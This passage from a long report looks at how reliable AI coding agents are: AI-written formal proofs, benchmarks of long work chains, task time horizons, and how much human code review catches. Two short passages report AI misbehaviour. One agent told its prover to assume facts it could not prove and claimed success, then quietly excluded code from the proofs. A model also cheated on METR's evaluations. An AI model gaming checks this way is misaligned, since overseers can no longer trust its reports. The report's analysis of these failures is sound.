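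An escape rate is the same sort of claim, but about changes instead of whole programs, so evidence for it can come from 3,000 clean changes but not from 3,000 successful tests of one change.

Confidence that a program has no faults also does not indicate how bad the program is if it does have them. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket, for example, had a fault that was certain to lose the mission. A single realistic test is enough to rule out a program that bad, so Bertolino and Strigini want evidence from realistic testing as well as evidence that the program has no faults.

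### What a formal proof guarantees

Formal proof can give stronger evidence than reading the code that a program has no faults of a particular kind. An engineer writes a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do, and proves that the code satisfies it. A separate program, the proof checker, verifies every step. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, gives the example of lean-zip, a data compression program written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. Its developers proved that compressing and then decompressing data returns the original for any data and any compression setting, which testers could not have established even by trying billions of files.

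Until recently, proving software correct took too much work for nearly all projects. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes the verification of seL4, the core of an operating system. Its 8,700 lines of C needed about 165,000 lines of proof, or 19 for every line of code. When the team later added one feature, updating the proofs took about a person-year. More automated methods took less work, but Amazon's cloud engineers found that a small, seemingly unrelated edit could make verification fail on code that had previously passed. A team shipping 1,000 changes a month could not have used either approach.

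AI has greatly reduced the work of formal verification. Donaldson spent a decade mainly on fuzzing because he couldn't get formal methods to scale, but he returned to large-scale verification after the models of late 2025 turned out to be much better at writing proofs. According to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), ordinary coding agents now write proofs better than systems built for the purpose. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), Claude Code, working with human reviewers, produced machine-checked proofs for more than thirty published algorithms.

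*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) provides the most useful figures on time and cost. At the German security company secunet, Philipp had AI agents write and verify a large collection of security software, including encryption and secure messaging. Two encryption schemes and a prototype of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI fees. One of the schemes, FrodoKEM, took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed six weeks for comparable work. Philipp estimates a saving of 20 to 40 times, but he calls the estimate illustrative, and it rests on a single comparison.

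Much larger projects followed in the autumn. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines and rule out memory errors for any input up to 64 megabytes. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Proofs are therefore as long as ever, but people no longer have to write them. Claude also found hundreds of faults that years of fuzzing had missed.

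*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents wrote over three million lines of proof covering the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a Linux program's entire run on x86, the most common type of desktop and server processor. Both projects deal with machine code instead of source code, so a compiler fault can't undermine the result.

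Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that proofs can themselves be wrong. The risk now is mostly that the proof checker has faults, and people found some in Lean in August 2026. In response, Lean users can now recheck a proof with four additional checkers, one of which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

### What the specification leaves out

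Littlewood and Strigini thought the deeper problem was that a proof concerns a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match what users need. AI hasn't removed this problem. In Philipp's SSH software, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for calculating encryption keys. Every proof and the opening exchange with another computer succeeded, but OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, couldn't read the first encrypted message. Nobody had specified the order of the fields, so no proof covered it.

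Many proofs also establish much less than the word "verified" suggests. Philipp's agents proved that some basic components, such as the AES cipher, calculate the right answer. For the messaging protocols and most of the newer encryption schemes, they proved only that the code avoids certain errors, such as reading outside the permitted memory. Anthropic's proofs for the 123 libraries are mostly of this kind. The AI-written version of `less` that accepted eleven options and ignored them could have been proved free of such errors, because ignoring an option doesn't corrupt memory. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, which break the unwritten rules of how a program should behave, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

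Specifications can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. The post also reports that for about 38 of 290 mathematical results OpenAI released with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed the checker could easily think so.

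Agents may also prove less than they were asked to. When Philipp's agent couldn't prove some of its code correct, it told the proof tool to assume the missing facts and reported success. Philipp caught this by reading the work and banned it. The agent then began excluding pieces of code from the proof. He couldn't ban exclusions automatically because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to be excluded.

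Philipp wrote no code or proofs himself. He chose the overall design, compared the specifications with the published standards, and watched for evasions of this kind. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, likewise think the hard part is now deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make (*The proof is in the spec*, 2026).

Formal proof could replace much of the hypothetical team's line-by-line review. For example, a person could review a specification that no customer can read another customer's records, and agents could then prove that each of the month's 1,000 changes preserves it. The person would need to review it again only if the specification or its assumptions changed. This works best where the requirement is short and stable, as it often is in security and data storage. Other specifications are too long to read comfortably. According to Xena, the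 formal statement of one famous theorem in algebra depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and its author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Much ordinary software, such as the code for a shop's changing discount rules, has no formal specification.

The team also cannot easily say how many nines a proof adds, because that depends on how often a specification that people have reviewed turns out to be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody kept count of "proved" properties that later turned out to be false. The 3/p rule would apply to such a count too, so a company would need about 3,000 reviewed specifications without a serious mistake to show that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong.

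## Whether errors multiply over a long chain of work

The estimates so far have treated each change separately, but coding agents often work through a long list of requests and build each change on the last. By the series rule, an agent that gets 95% of requests right would get 20 in a row right only 36% of the time, which would be a strong reason to have somebody check the work along the way. However, the rule assumes that nobody repairs a mistake and that a mistake at one step doesn't change the risk at the next. An agent might fix its mistake, or build on it and make later mistakes more likely.

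### Twenty requests in a row

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Amazon researchers Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten coding agents on long chains of work. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests each, built from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. For each request, they took a stretch of history in which the developers had changed code and tests together, and an AI model wrote a specification from the new tests. The agents never saw those tests. A chain went into the benchmark only if the developers' own code passed every hidden test at every stage.

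Each agent received one request at a time, each in a new conversation, with the code as the agent had left it after the previous request. It could run the program and write its own tests, and it submitted the change when it thought it had finished. A grader then ran the hidden tests for that request and all the earlier ones. The agent never learned the result, and the next request followed whether or not the tests passed. Every agent attempted every chain eight times.

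After 20 requests, the code passed every hidden test in 51% of attempts on average. The agent completed every request the first time, without ever breaking something that used to work, in only 39% of attempts. The table shows six of the agents on their first attempt at each chain. The failure rate is the chance that a request causes a failure in a chain that has had none so far, and the prediction compounds that rate over 20 requests.

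| Agent | Failure rate per request | Chains with no failure, predicted | Chains with no failure, observed | Chains correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.8% | 57% | 56% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.1% | 53% | 51% | 61% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.5% | 40% | 38% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.6% | 39% | 36% | 51% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.3% | 34% | 33% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.1% | 29% | 28% | 38% |

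The prediction is less than three percentage points too high for all ten agents, so up to the first mistake, errors multiply much as the series rule predicts. But the failure rate is only roughly constant. For every agent, it was at least as high over the last five requests as over the first five, and for GPT-6 Astra it doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%.

The benchmark probably somewhat understates how well agents would do in a well-run team, because some hidden tests required more than the specification did. An AI judge that re-ran the doubtful cases attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures, or one in six, to the tests. Removing a sixth of the failures would raise the share of chains that a typical agent completes without failure from about 40% to 47%.

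The agents also lacked the tests that a team normally keeps from each finished request and reruns after later changes, because BOBA-Bench hid them. In a side experiment, Cuadron and Gupta left the tests for earlier requests in the project, and two agents' success rates on the next request rose by four to five percentage points. Those agents had been failing only 6–7% of the time, so keeping the old tests removed most of their failures, although the tests also revealed names and conventions that later tests expected. However, half of the projects started with fewer than about 420 lines of code, and agents may find it harder to avoid mistakes in larger ones.

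### Building on an unnoticed mistake

The failure rate rises after the first mistake. The agents caused a new failure at 6.6% of requests when everything earlier still worked, and at 15.8% when something was already broken. Part of that gap arises because mistakes cluster in the difficult stretches of a project. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of earlier mistakes, Cuadron and Gupta had three agents attempt the same requests starting from the developers' correct code. The agents failed 6–14% of the time, compared with 22–29% when they built on their own unnoticed mistakes. The difference could be chance for one of them, Claude Fable 5, but it is clear for the other two.

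When an agent's earlier work had passed every test, the agent did nearly as well on the next request as it did on human-written code, with a gap of under four points for every agent. The general quality of the agents' code was therefore not the cause.

In one chain, request 8 asked GPT-5.6 to add three decorators (labels that a programmer attaches to a function) to a library for command-line programs, which it did correctly. Request 9 asked for the decorators to work in combination. The agent, now in a new conversation, saw from the project's history that the decorators had only just been added, concluded that it had no earlier behaviour to preserve, and redesigned them. The combination worked, but two of the decorators no longer worked alone. A reviewer who tested only the new feature would have found nothing wrong, and the fault stayed in the code for the rest of the chain. In nearly four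 in ten first failures, the new feature likewise worked but something older broke.

Agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but a passing run was almost no evidence that a submission was free of faults. Submissions that followed a passing run failed 8.3% of the time, against 8.6% for all submissions. The tests may still have helped, because the agents had presumably fixed whatever faults they exposed. Agents seldom found and fixed the remaining faults later. Of the hidden tests that failed at some point in a chain, only 27% ever passed again. Those late repairs explain why 51% of chains ended correctly when only 39% had been correct throughout.

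The rate at which an agent writes faults depends partly on how many earlier faults got through, which complicates the accounting rule because the rule treats that rate as a fixed property of the agent. Suppose the hypothetical team's agents write faulty changes 5% of the time on sound code and 10% of the time on code with an unnoticed fault, and a fifth of changes build on code with an unnoticed fault. The overall rate is then 6%, and the reviewer must catch 83% of the faults that pass the automated checks, up from 80%. The difference is small, but catching one fault also prevents some later ones.

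### What one message from outside recovers

Cuadron and Gupta next tested how little an observer needs to tell the agent. After a failed request, they told the agent only that external verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work before the next request. The average share of chains that ended correctly rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from one point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3 and was statistically clear for seven of the ten agents.

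In a version of the experiment where five agents each kept one conversation for the whole chain, they failed the next request 3–12% of the time after a successful repair, about as rarely as on code that had never been wrong. After an unsuccessful repair, they failed it 23–31% of the time. Restarting on the same broken code without the message didn't help, so the information in the message made the difference.

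Agents also made better use of the message when they could remember the work. Those that kept one conversation repaired 29–45% of their mistakes at the first attempt, while those that started fresh repaired between a tenth and a third. Agents that started fresh also had to rediscover their own code and sometimes broke other parts of it, which raised the share of chains in which something broke by three to nine percentage points.

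GPT-5.6 repaired 46% of its mistakes when the message named the failing tests, compared with 30% when the message said only that the work had failed. It needed four rounds of the less specific message to do as well. For a human reviewer, this means that a short description of what went wrong can help as much as several rejections without one.

These verdicts were always correct because the grader had the hidden tests. No reviewer would be that reliable. When the grader wrongly rejected one in ten correct submissions, completion fell by at most two points, although rejecting half of them removed most of the gain. Missed faults are a greater worry than false alarms, and a second agent can't easily supply the verdict, because the same agents were barely better than chance at judging finished work.

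### Constant and falling hazard rates

A single long task may lack the natural places to stop and check for mistakes that a chain of separate requests has, so researchers have tried to infer what happens during one from how success rates fall as tasks get longer. Most of the evidence comes from METR. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve to each agent's chance of success. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

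The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, noticed that a constant hazard rate fitted these data well. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, so it has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If its 50% horizon is T₅₀, it completes a task of length t with probability

0.5^(t / T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This is the series rule with minutes in place of parts. The horizon for any other success probability p follows from it:

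T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15.

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a number k, called the shape, so that the hazard rate can change during a task:

0.5^((t / T₅₀)^k)

The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. An extra parameter always improves the fit, but Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, found the result convincing because k was clearly below 1 for every model. It was mostly around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower hazard rates throughout, but k had hardly changed.

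The shape of the curve relating success rate to task length makes little difference near 50% reliability but a large one at the reliability most software needs. The table gives the horizons of an agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks.

| Chance of success | Constant hazard rate | Weibull curve with shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
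| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

METR itself uses a log-logistic curve, in which β sets how steeply success falls:

1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)^β)

It fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve. But Ord says its 99% horizon is about 20 times as long, which would be about ten minutes in this example. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve, but he mainly concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizon.

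The shape also affects how long it takes to gain a nine of reliability. With a constant hazard rate, each nine after the second divides the horizon by ten. In 2025 METR found that horizons doubled every seven months, so on tasks of a given length each of those nines would take about two years. That is consistent with Karpathy's rule that every nine takes the same amount of work, provided the work continues at a steady pace. With a shape of 0.6, each nine divides the horizon by 46 and takes more than three years.

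### Current horizons

Progress has since sped up. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and similar models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months. If that pace continues, each later nine of reliability would take about a year with a constant hazard rate and about 20 months with a shape parameter of 0.6.

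Horizons at an 80% success rate are much shorter than at 50%. METR's 2025 figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. If the same ratio holds for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 80% horizon is about seven hours.

All these figures have become less certain as agents outgrow METR's tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that correcting a statistical error had shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model cheated so often, by exploiting bugs or using forbidden strategies, that its horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those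 attempts. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

A team can't work out how much review it needs from a 50% horizon alone, even an exact one. If an agent with a 40-hour horizon makes a change that would take a person one hour, it gets the change wrong 1.7% of the time with a constant hazard rate and 7.3% of the time with a shape of 0.6. If the hypothetical team's changes were all like this, its reviewer would have to catch 42% of the faults left by the automated checks in the first case and 86% in the second. METR's tasks are also self-contained and automatically scored, unlike most changes to a large codebase, so a team would do better to measure its own fault rate than to derive one from a horizon.

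### What success curves cannot show

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a falling hazard rate in curves like METR's cannot show that an agent that has got through the first few hours of a task is unlikely to fail later, because tasks differ in difficulty as well as in length. A team therefore cannot use such curves to justify concentrating its checks near the start of a long task.

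Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. On average, an agent has a 25.5% chance of failing in the first hour. After five hours, it has failed nearly all the hard tasks, so the tasks still going are mostly easy, and the average chance of failure in the sixth hour is only 2.6%. The hazard rate seems to have fallen by a factor of ten, even though it stayed constant within each task.

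Zhao shows that any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate, but tasks with rising hazard rates could produce exactly the same curve. In Zhao's main model, each task has a Weibull hazard with the same shape k, and tasks differ only in overall difficulty. The curve then shows only that k is at least β. The value of β is 1 or less exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, so its hazard rate within a task could have been falling, constant or rising.

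Running each task more than once helps. If two runs of the same task nearly always end the same way, the tasks must vary a great deal in difficulty, and that variation can explain more of the curve. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of a task of length t both succeed equals the chance that a single run succeeds on a task of length

2^(1/k) × t

so the two success rates together determine k. Zhao applied this to METR's published runs. In the older of two datasets, k was clearly above 1 for all five leading models, which would mean that their hazard rates rise during a task. In the newer dataset it was clearly above 1 for nine of ten leading models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually been timed on. Ord's falling hazard rate therefore has little support from these data, and a rising one isn't established either.

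Even repeated runs depend on the assumption that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short task. An agent's final results can't confirm this, so Zhao designed tasks in which a program can check the answer to every step. Each task starts with a number and applies a list of simple calculations to it in order. The first 24 steps of the 48-step version are identical to the whole 24-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. The same effect appeared in three further experiments, one with another model.

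The model did worse on the same steps when more steps followed them. Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, though these added only 144 tokens (word fragments) for Qwen3-8B. When Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and asked for the second half as a new task, the error rate fell to that of a short task. This supports checking long work partway through and restarting from a confirmed result. But the experiments tested two small models on arithmetic, so the size of the effect in software is unknown.

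BOBA-Bench avoids this problem because its agents get one request at a time and can't tell how long the chain will be. Its chains also vary widely in difficulty. On the first attempt, all ten agents failed the same 44 of the 280 chains and completed the same 46. If failures were independent, less than one chain of either kind would be expected. By Zhao's argument, this much variation should make the failure rate appear to fall along the chain as the hard chains drop out. The rate instead stayed level or rose, so the risk of a first mistake probably goes up within a typical chain, perhaps because each finished request adds behaviour that the next one can break.

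### Voting on every step

A long chain of work can be completed without errors. In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that their system, MAKER, had made 1,048,575 correct moves in a row in the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes at least that many moves (2²⁰ − 1). An agent that averaged one uncorrected mistake per 1,000 moves would have essentially no chance of finishing.

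MAKER treats every move as a separate small question. A fresh agent, running on the small model GPT-4.1-mini, sees the current position and the strategy to follow, and proposes one move. Other agents answer the same question independently until one answer is v votes ahead of all the others. If a single answer is right with probability p, and the only competition is one particular wrong answer, the winning answer is right with probability

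1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^v)

The chance that all s moves are right is this number to the power s. If p is 99%, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing the whole puzzle without a mistake, and a lead of four gives a 99% chance. Raising the lead by one vote adds about two nines to the reliability of each move and takes roughly one more answer from the model per move. The lead a task needs therefore grows only with the logarithm of its length, and a chain a hundred times as long needs a lead just one vote larger.

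This is redundancy in series, and it shows that the reliability of a long chain depends less on the agent's error rate than on how often something corrects its errors. But the method has demanding conditions. Somebody has to divide the task into small steps in advance, and in this case the prompt also contained the strategy. The right answer must also be the model's most common answer at every step. If the model is right only 40% of the time on some step, requiring a lead of four votes reduces the chance of a right answer to 16%. The system must also be able to tell when two answers agree. This is easy for moves in a puzzle but harder for code, because two correct programs may not have a line in common.

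The formula also assumes that separate answers go wrong independently. MAKER discards answers that are too long or badly formatted, partly because a confused model tends to repeat its mistakes. In a pilot study of the same puzzle, Zhao found that the failures concentrated on one systematic error. In BOBA-Bench, when two different agents both failed a chain, they made their first mistake at the same request 45% of the time, compared with 5% if they had failed independently. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted the chain with the decorators eight times and broke the same two decorators every time, so a vote among those attempts would have approved the mistake. Voting may still help with routine steps that have exact answers, but on difficult requests a team needs a check that isn't affected by the agent's misunderstanding.

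### Where in a chain to check

If a team can afford only one thorough check before the final one, the best place for it depends on the hazard rate. Take a chain of 20 requests in which an agent fails 5% of requests on sound code and 10% once an unnoticed mistake is in place. A check after request m that finds and repairs everything wrong prevents, on average, this many later failures:

(1 − 0.95^m) × (1 − 0.95^(20 − m))

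The first factor is the chance that there is a mistake to find by the time of the check. The second is the chance that the remaining requests would have caused at least one failure even on sound code, so it measures the remaining risk that an unnoticed mistake could increase. The result is largest when the check comes halfway through, at 0.16 failures, and is about a fifth of that after the first or nineteenth request. Without the check, the chain would have about 1.4 failures, so preventing knock-on mistakes is a fairly modest benefit. Most of the value of a check still comes from the faults it catches directly.

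If the hazard rate changes along the chain, the best place for a check is where half of the total hazard has passed. That is after the sixth request with a Weibull shape of 0.6, and after the fourteenth with a shape of 2. The dispute between Ord and Zhao therefore affects where someone supervising an agent should check its work. The BOBA-Bench results favour a check in the middle or slightly later.

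In real work, requests depend on one another less evenly than this. In BOBA-Bench, 73% of the requests after the first relied on a function or module from an earlier request, but only 29% relied on one from the request immediately before. A mistake in a widely used component can spoil many later changes, while one in an isolated feature may never affect anything else. Cuadron and Gupta advise users to try out a feature before they ask for anything that builds on it, which is probably a better way to decide when to check than counting requests.

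Better data could settle where the risk lies. Zhao wants evaluators to check at fixed points whether each run is still correct, and to run short and long versions of the same task with identical openings. For METR's tasks, that would mean recording when an agent first went wrong as well as whether it finished. BOBA-Bench already has eight attempts at every chain and a verdict after every request, and Cuadron and Gupta have released their records, so somebody could use the repeated attempts to distinguish the effect of some chains being harder than others from a risk of error that rises along a chain. A software team can collect similar evidence from its own work by recording which change introduced each fault it finds and which later changes were built on top.

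## How many faults human reviewers catch, and how much they can read

The agents in BOBA-Bench learned that their work had failed from a grader that was always right. Most software teams rely on colleagues to judge their work, and colleagues miss some faults. The hypothetical team that ships 1,000 changes a month needs a reviewer who catches 80% of the faults that get past its automated checks. Formal inspection has occasionally reached that rate, but ordinary code review probably catches between a fifth and a third of faults. Reviewers also now comment on far fewer problems per line than they did in early 2024.

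### From inspection meetings to quick approvals

Michael Fagan of IBM described the classic inspection method in *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976). Four people, one of them a trained moderator, studied the code separately and then met to go through it. For systems software, Fagan suggested preparing at about 125 lines an hour and inspecting at about 150, in meetings of no more than two hours. In a trial on a business program, inspections of the design and the code found 82% of the faults found during development.

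A detection rate of 82% would be just enough for the hypothetical team. But Fagan could count only known faults, so the true rate was probably lower. His inspectors also saw the code before testing had removed the easier faults.

Most companies later adopted a much lighter practice, in which one colleague reads the change on a screen and approves it. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski and colleagues, 2018) examined nine million changes at Google. The median change affected 24 lines, and more than three-quarters of changes had a single reviewer. Half of all reviews finished within four hours, and developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing.

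Bacchelli and Bird (2013) found that developers and managers at Microsoft most often gave finding faults as the reason for code review, but only about one in seven of the 570 review comments in the study's sample concerned a fault. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), also at Microsoft, put the share at about 15%. Critics of review, including Monperrus, draw on this research, but the blog Entropic Thoughts points out that 15% is the share of comments that concern faults, not the share of faults that reviewers catch. A reviewer who makes 100 comments, 15 of them about faults, may have found every fault in the code or only a small fraction of them.

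Steve McConnell's handbook *Code Complete* (2004) collects detection rates from earlier studies. Informal code reviews caught 20% to 35% of faults, most often about 25%, and formal inspections caught 45% to 70%, most often about 60%. The table applies these rates to the five faults a month that get past the hypothetical team's automated checks.

| Kind of review | Detection rate | Nines added | Faulty changes shipped per month |
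|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 5 |
| Informal, typical | 25% | 0.12 | 3.75 |
| Informal, best | 35% | 0.19 | 3.25 |
| Formal, typical | 60% | 0.40 | 2 |
| Formal, best | 70% | 0.52 | 1.5 |
| Fagan's trial | 82% | 0.74 | 0.9 |

Only Fagan's result would meet the target of one faulty change a month. The measurements are old and come from people reading human-written code, so they are a rough guide at best, but nothing newer seems to cover both kinds of review.

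A team can't assume that a quick approval catches as large a share of faults as an inspection. Inspectors prepare in advance, read slowly and have no other job during the meeting. There are also more of them, which alone could explain much of the difference. If four people each caught 35% of the faults, and their misses were independent, together they would catch 82%, the same as Fagan's inspectors.

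### How closely people read AI-written changes

The main 2026 studies of people reviewing AI-written changes measured how often they reviewed and commented, and none measured what share of the faults they caught. That still puts a limit on the detection rate. If faults are spread evenly over all changes,

human detection rate = share of changes people read × share of faults they catch in those changes

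*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI agents proposed to popular open-source projects on GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review, and only AI agents reviewed another 23%. People visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%. Even if they had caught every fault in those changes, their detection rate over all the changes would have been 16%, or less than a tenth of a nine.

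The true share of changes that people read is higher, because Duma and colleagues counted a change as unreviewed if somebody approved it without comment. The low figure may also reflect how little reviewing some projects do. In projects with both agent-written and human-written changes, people visibly took part in reviewing 30% of the agent-written changes and 31% of the human-written ones.

But in those projects, about a quarter of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Duma and colleagues counted brief comments such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as ordinary review, so even an ordinary review comment doesn't prove that somebody studied the code.

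Reviewers are paying less attention to human-written code too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations on GitHub, mostly prominent AI developers. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes. But by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 level for changes with no sign of AI use and 36% for AI-assisted changes. Some of that decline may be harmless, since AI reviewers now raise many of the simpler points first, and AI-written code may contain more routine lines. A manager who looked only at the share of changes reviewed would not see the decline.

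The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI within a year. They did so in ten months, going from 21 to 44 changes per developer a month, and the median change grew from 35 lines to 61.

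The total number of changes roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company's review practice changed accordingly:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
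| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

By April 2026, nobody had reviewed 32% of the changes. If those were as likely to be faulty as the rest, perfect reviewers could have caught only 68% of the faults, which is less than the hypothetical team needs. Reviewers who caught a quarter of the faults in what they read would have caught 17% overall. If the company sent its riskier changes to people, as it may have, reviewers would have caught a larger share of the faults.

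The fall in written comments is harder to interpret, because a reviewer who reads a sound change carefully has no reason to comment. But the median reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after the increase, while silent approvals roughly doubled. If reviewers had kept reading as closely, they should have found more to comment on as the number of changes grew, unless the AI tools had already caught the problems. It looks as though each reviewer could read only a fixed amount carefully and approved the rest without reading it as closely.

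Reviewers treated AI-written changes at least as carefully as others. After allowing for author, month and size, He and colleagues found that AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took 20% longer to go from first review to release into the codebase. They found no increase in rounds of revision, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code.

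### What a steady revert rate shows

He and colleagues found that when reviewers at this company stopped reading so closely, the share of changes that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. If the reviewers had been catching many faults, one might expect that share to rise as more faults got through.

That is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It also slightly weakens the case for mandatory review, because it suggests the lost comments hadn't been preventing many faults that show up quickly. But AI review expanded over the same period and may have caught faults that people were now missing, and the code may have improved.

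A team's revert rate may barely change even when its escape rate changes a lot. Suppose 2% of the hypothetical team's changes are reverts made for reasons unrelated to faults, such as a change of plan. Suppose also that the team soon notices half the faults it ships, and that it reverts two-fifths of the faulty changes it notices and repairs the rest with new changes. If the team dropped a reviewer who had been catching half the faults that would otherwise have shipped, its escape rate would double from 0.25% to 0.5%. Reverts would rise only from 20.5 a month to 21, far too small an increase to notice among ordinary monthly variation.

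He and colleagues also checked whether authors followed AI-written changes with bug fixes in the same repository within 7 or 14 days. Authors did so more often than after other changes, but they also added new features more often, by nearly the same margin, so they were probably just busier. A 14-day check would also miss more than half of the bugs in a sample from Qodo, a company that sells review tools. Qodo traced 1,258 bugs that developers eventually fixed and found a median of 16 days between the change that introduced a bug and the one that fixed it. For 18% of the bugs, the gap was over three months. Neither company's figures include faults that nobody has found yet.

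Microsoft's outage in November 2026 came from a fault that every early measure would have missed. The outage began on 12 November and disrupted Outlook email and many other Microsoft 365 services for almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to a dormant Windows fault in the servers that direct traffic to its email service. Three conditions together triggered the fault: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft's systems could normally have handled all three at once.

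*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports, from Microsoft's preliminary findings, that a July update introduced the fault. The update made processes compete for the same resource. This was worse on machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had focused its load tests on machines with fewer. The update passed those tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. When it failed, it was too old for Microsoft's usual rollback tools to undo quickly, so engineers had to write a new update to restore the earlier behaviour. Until November, anyone counting reverts or early bug fixes would have classed the July update as sound.

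Microsoft's explanation concerns testing, so the outage isn't proof that a human reviewer missed something. To see the danger, a reviewer would have needed to know which machines ran the code and how busy they could get.

### What happens as the review queue fills

Reading every change as Fagan's inspectors did would be far too slow for the hypothetical team. At the company He and colleagues studied, changes in April 2026 averaged about 290 lines, much more than the median because a few were very large. At Fagan's rates for systems software, four people would need about 17 hours between them to prepare for and inspect a change of that size. For 1,000 changes a month, the team would need more than 100 full-time inspectors. Fagan allowed faster reading for simpler business software, but even at twice the speed the team would need more than 50 inspectors.

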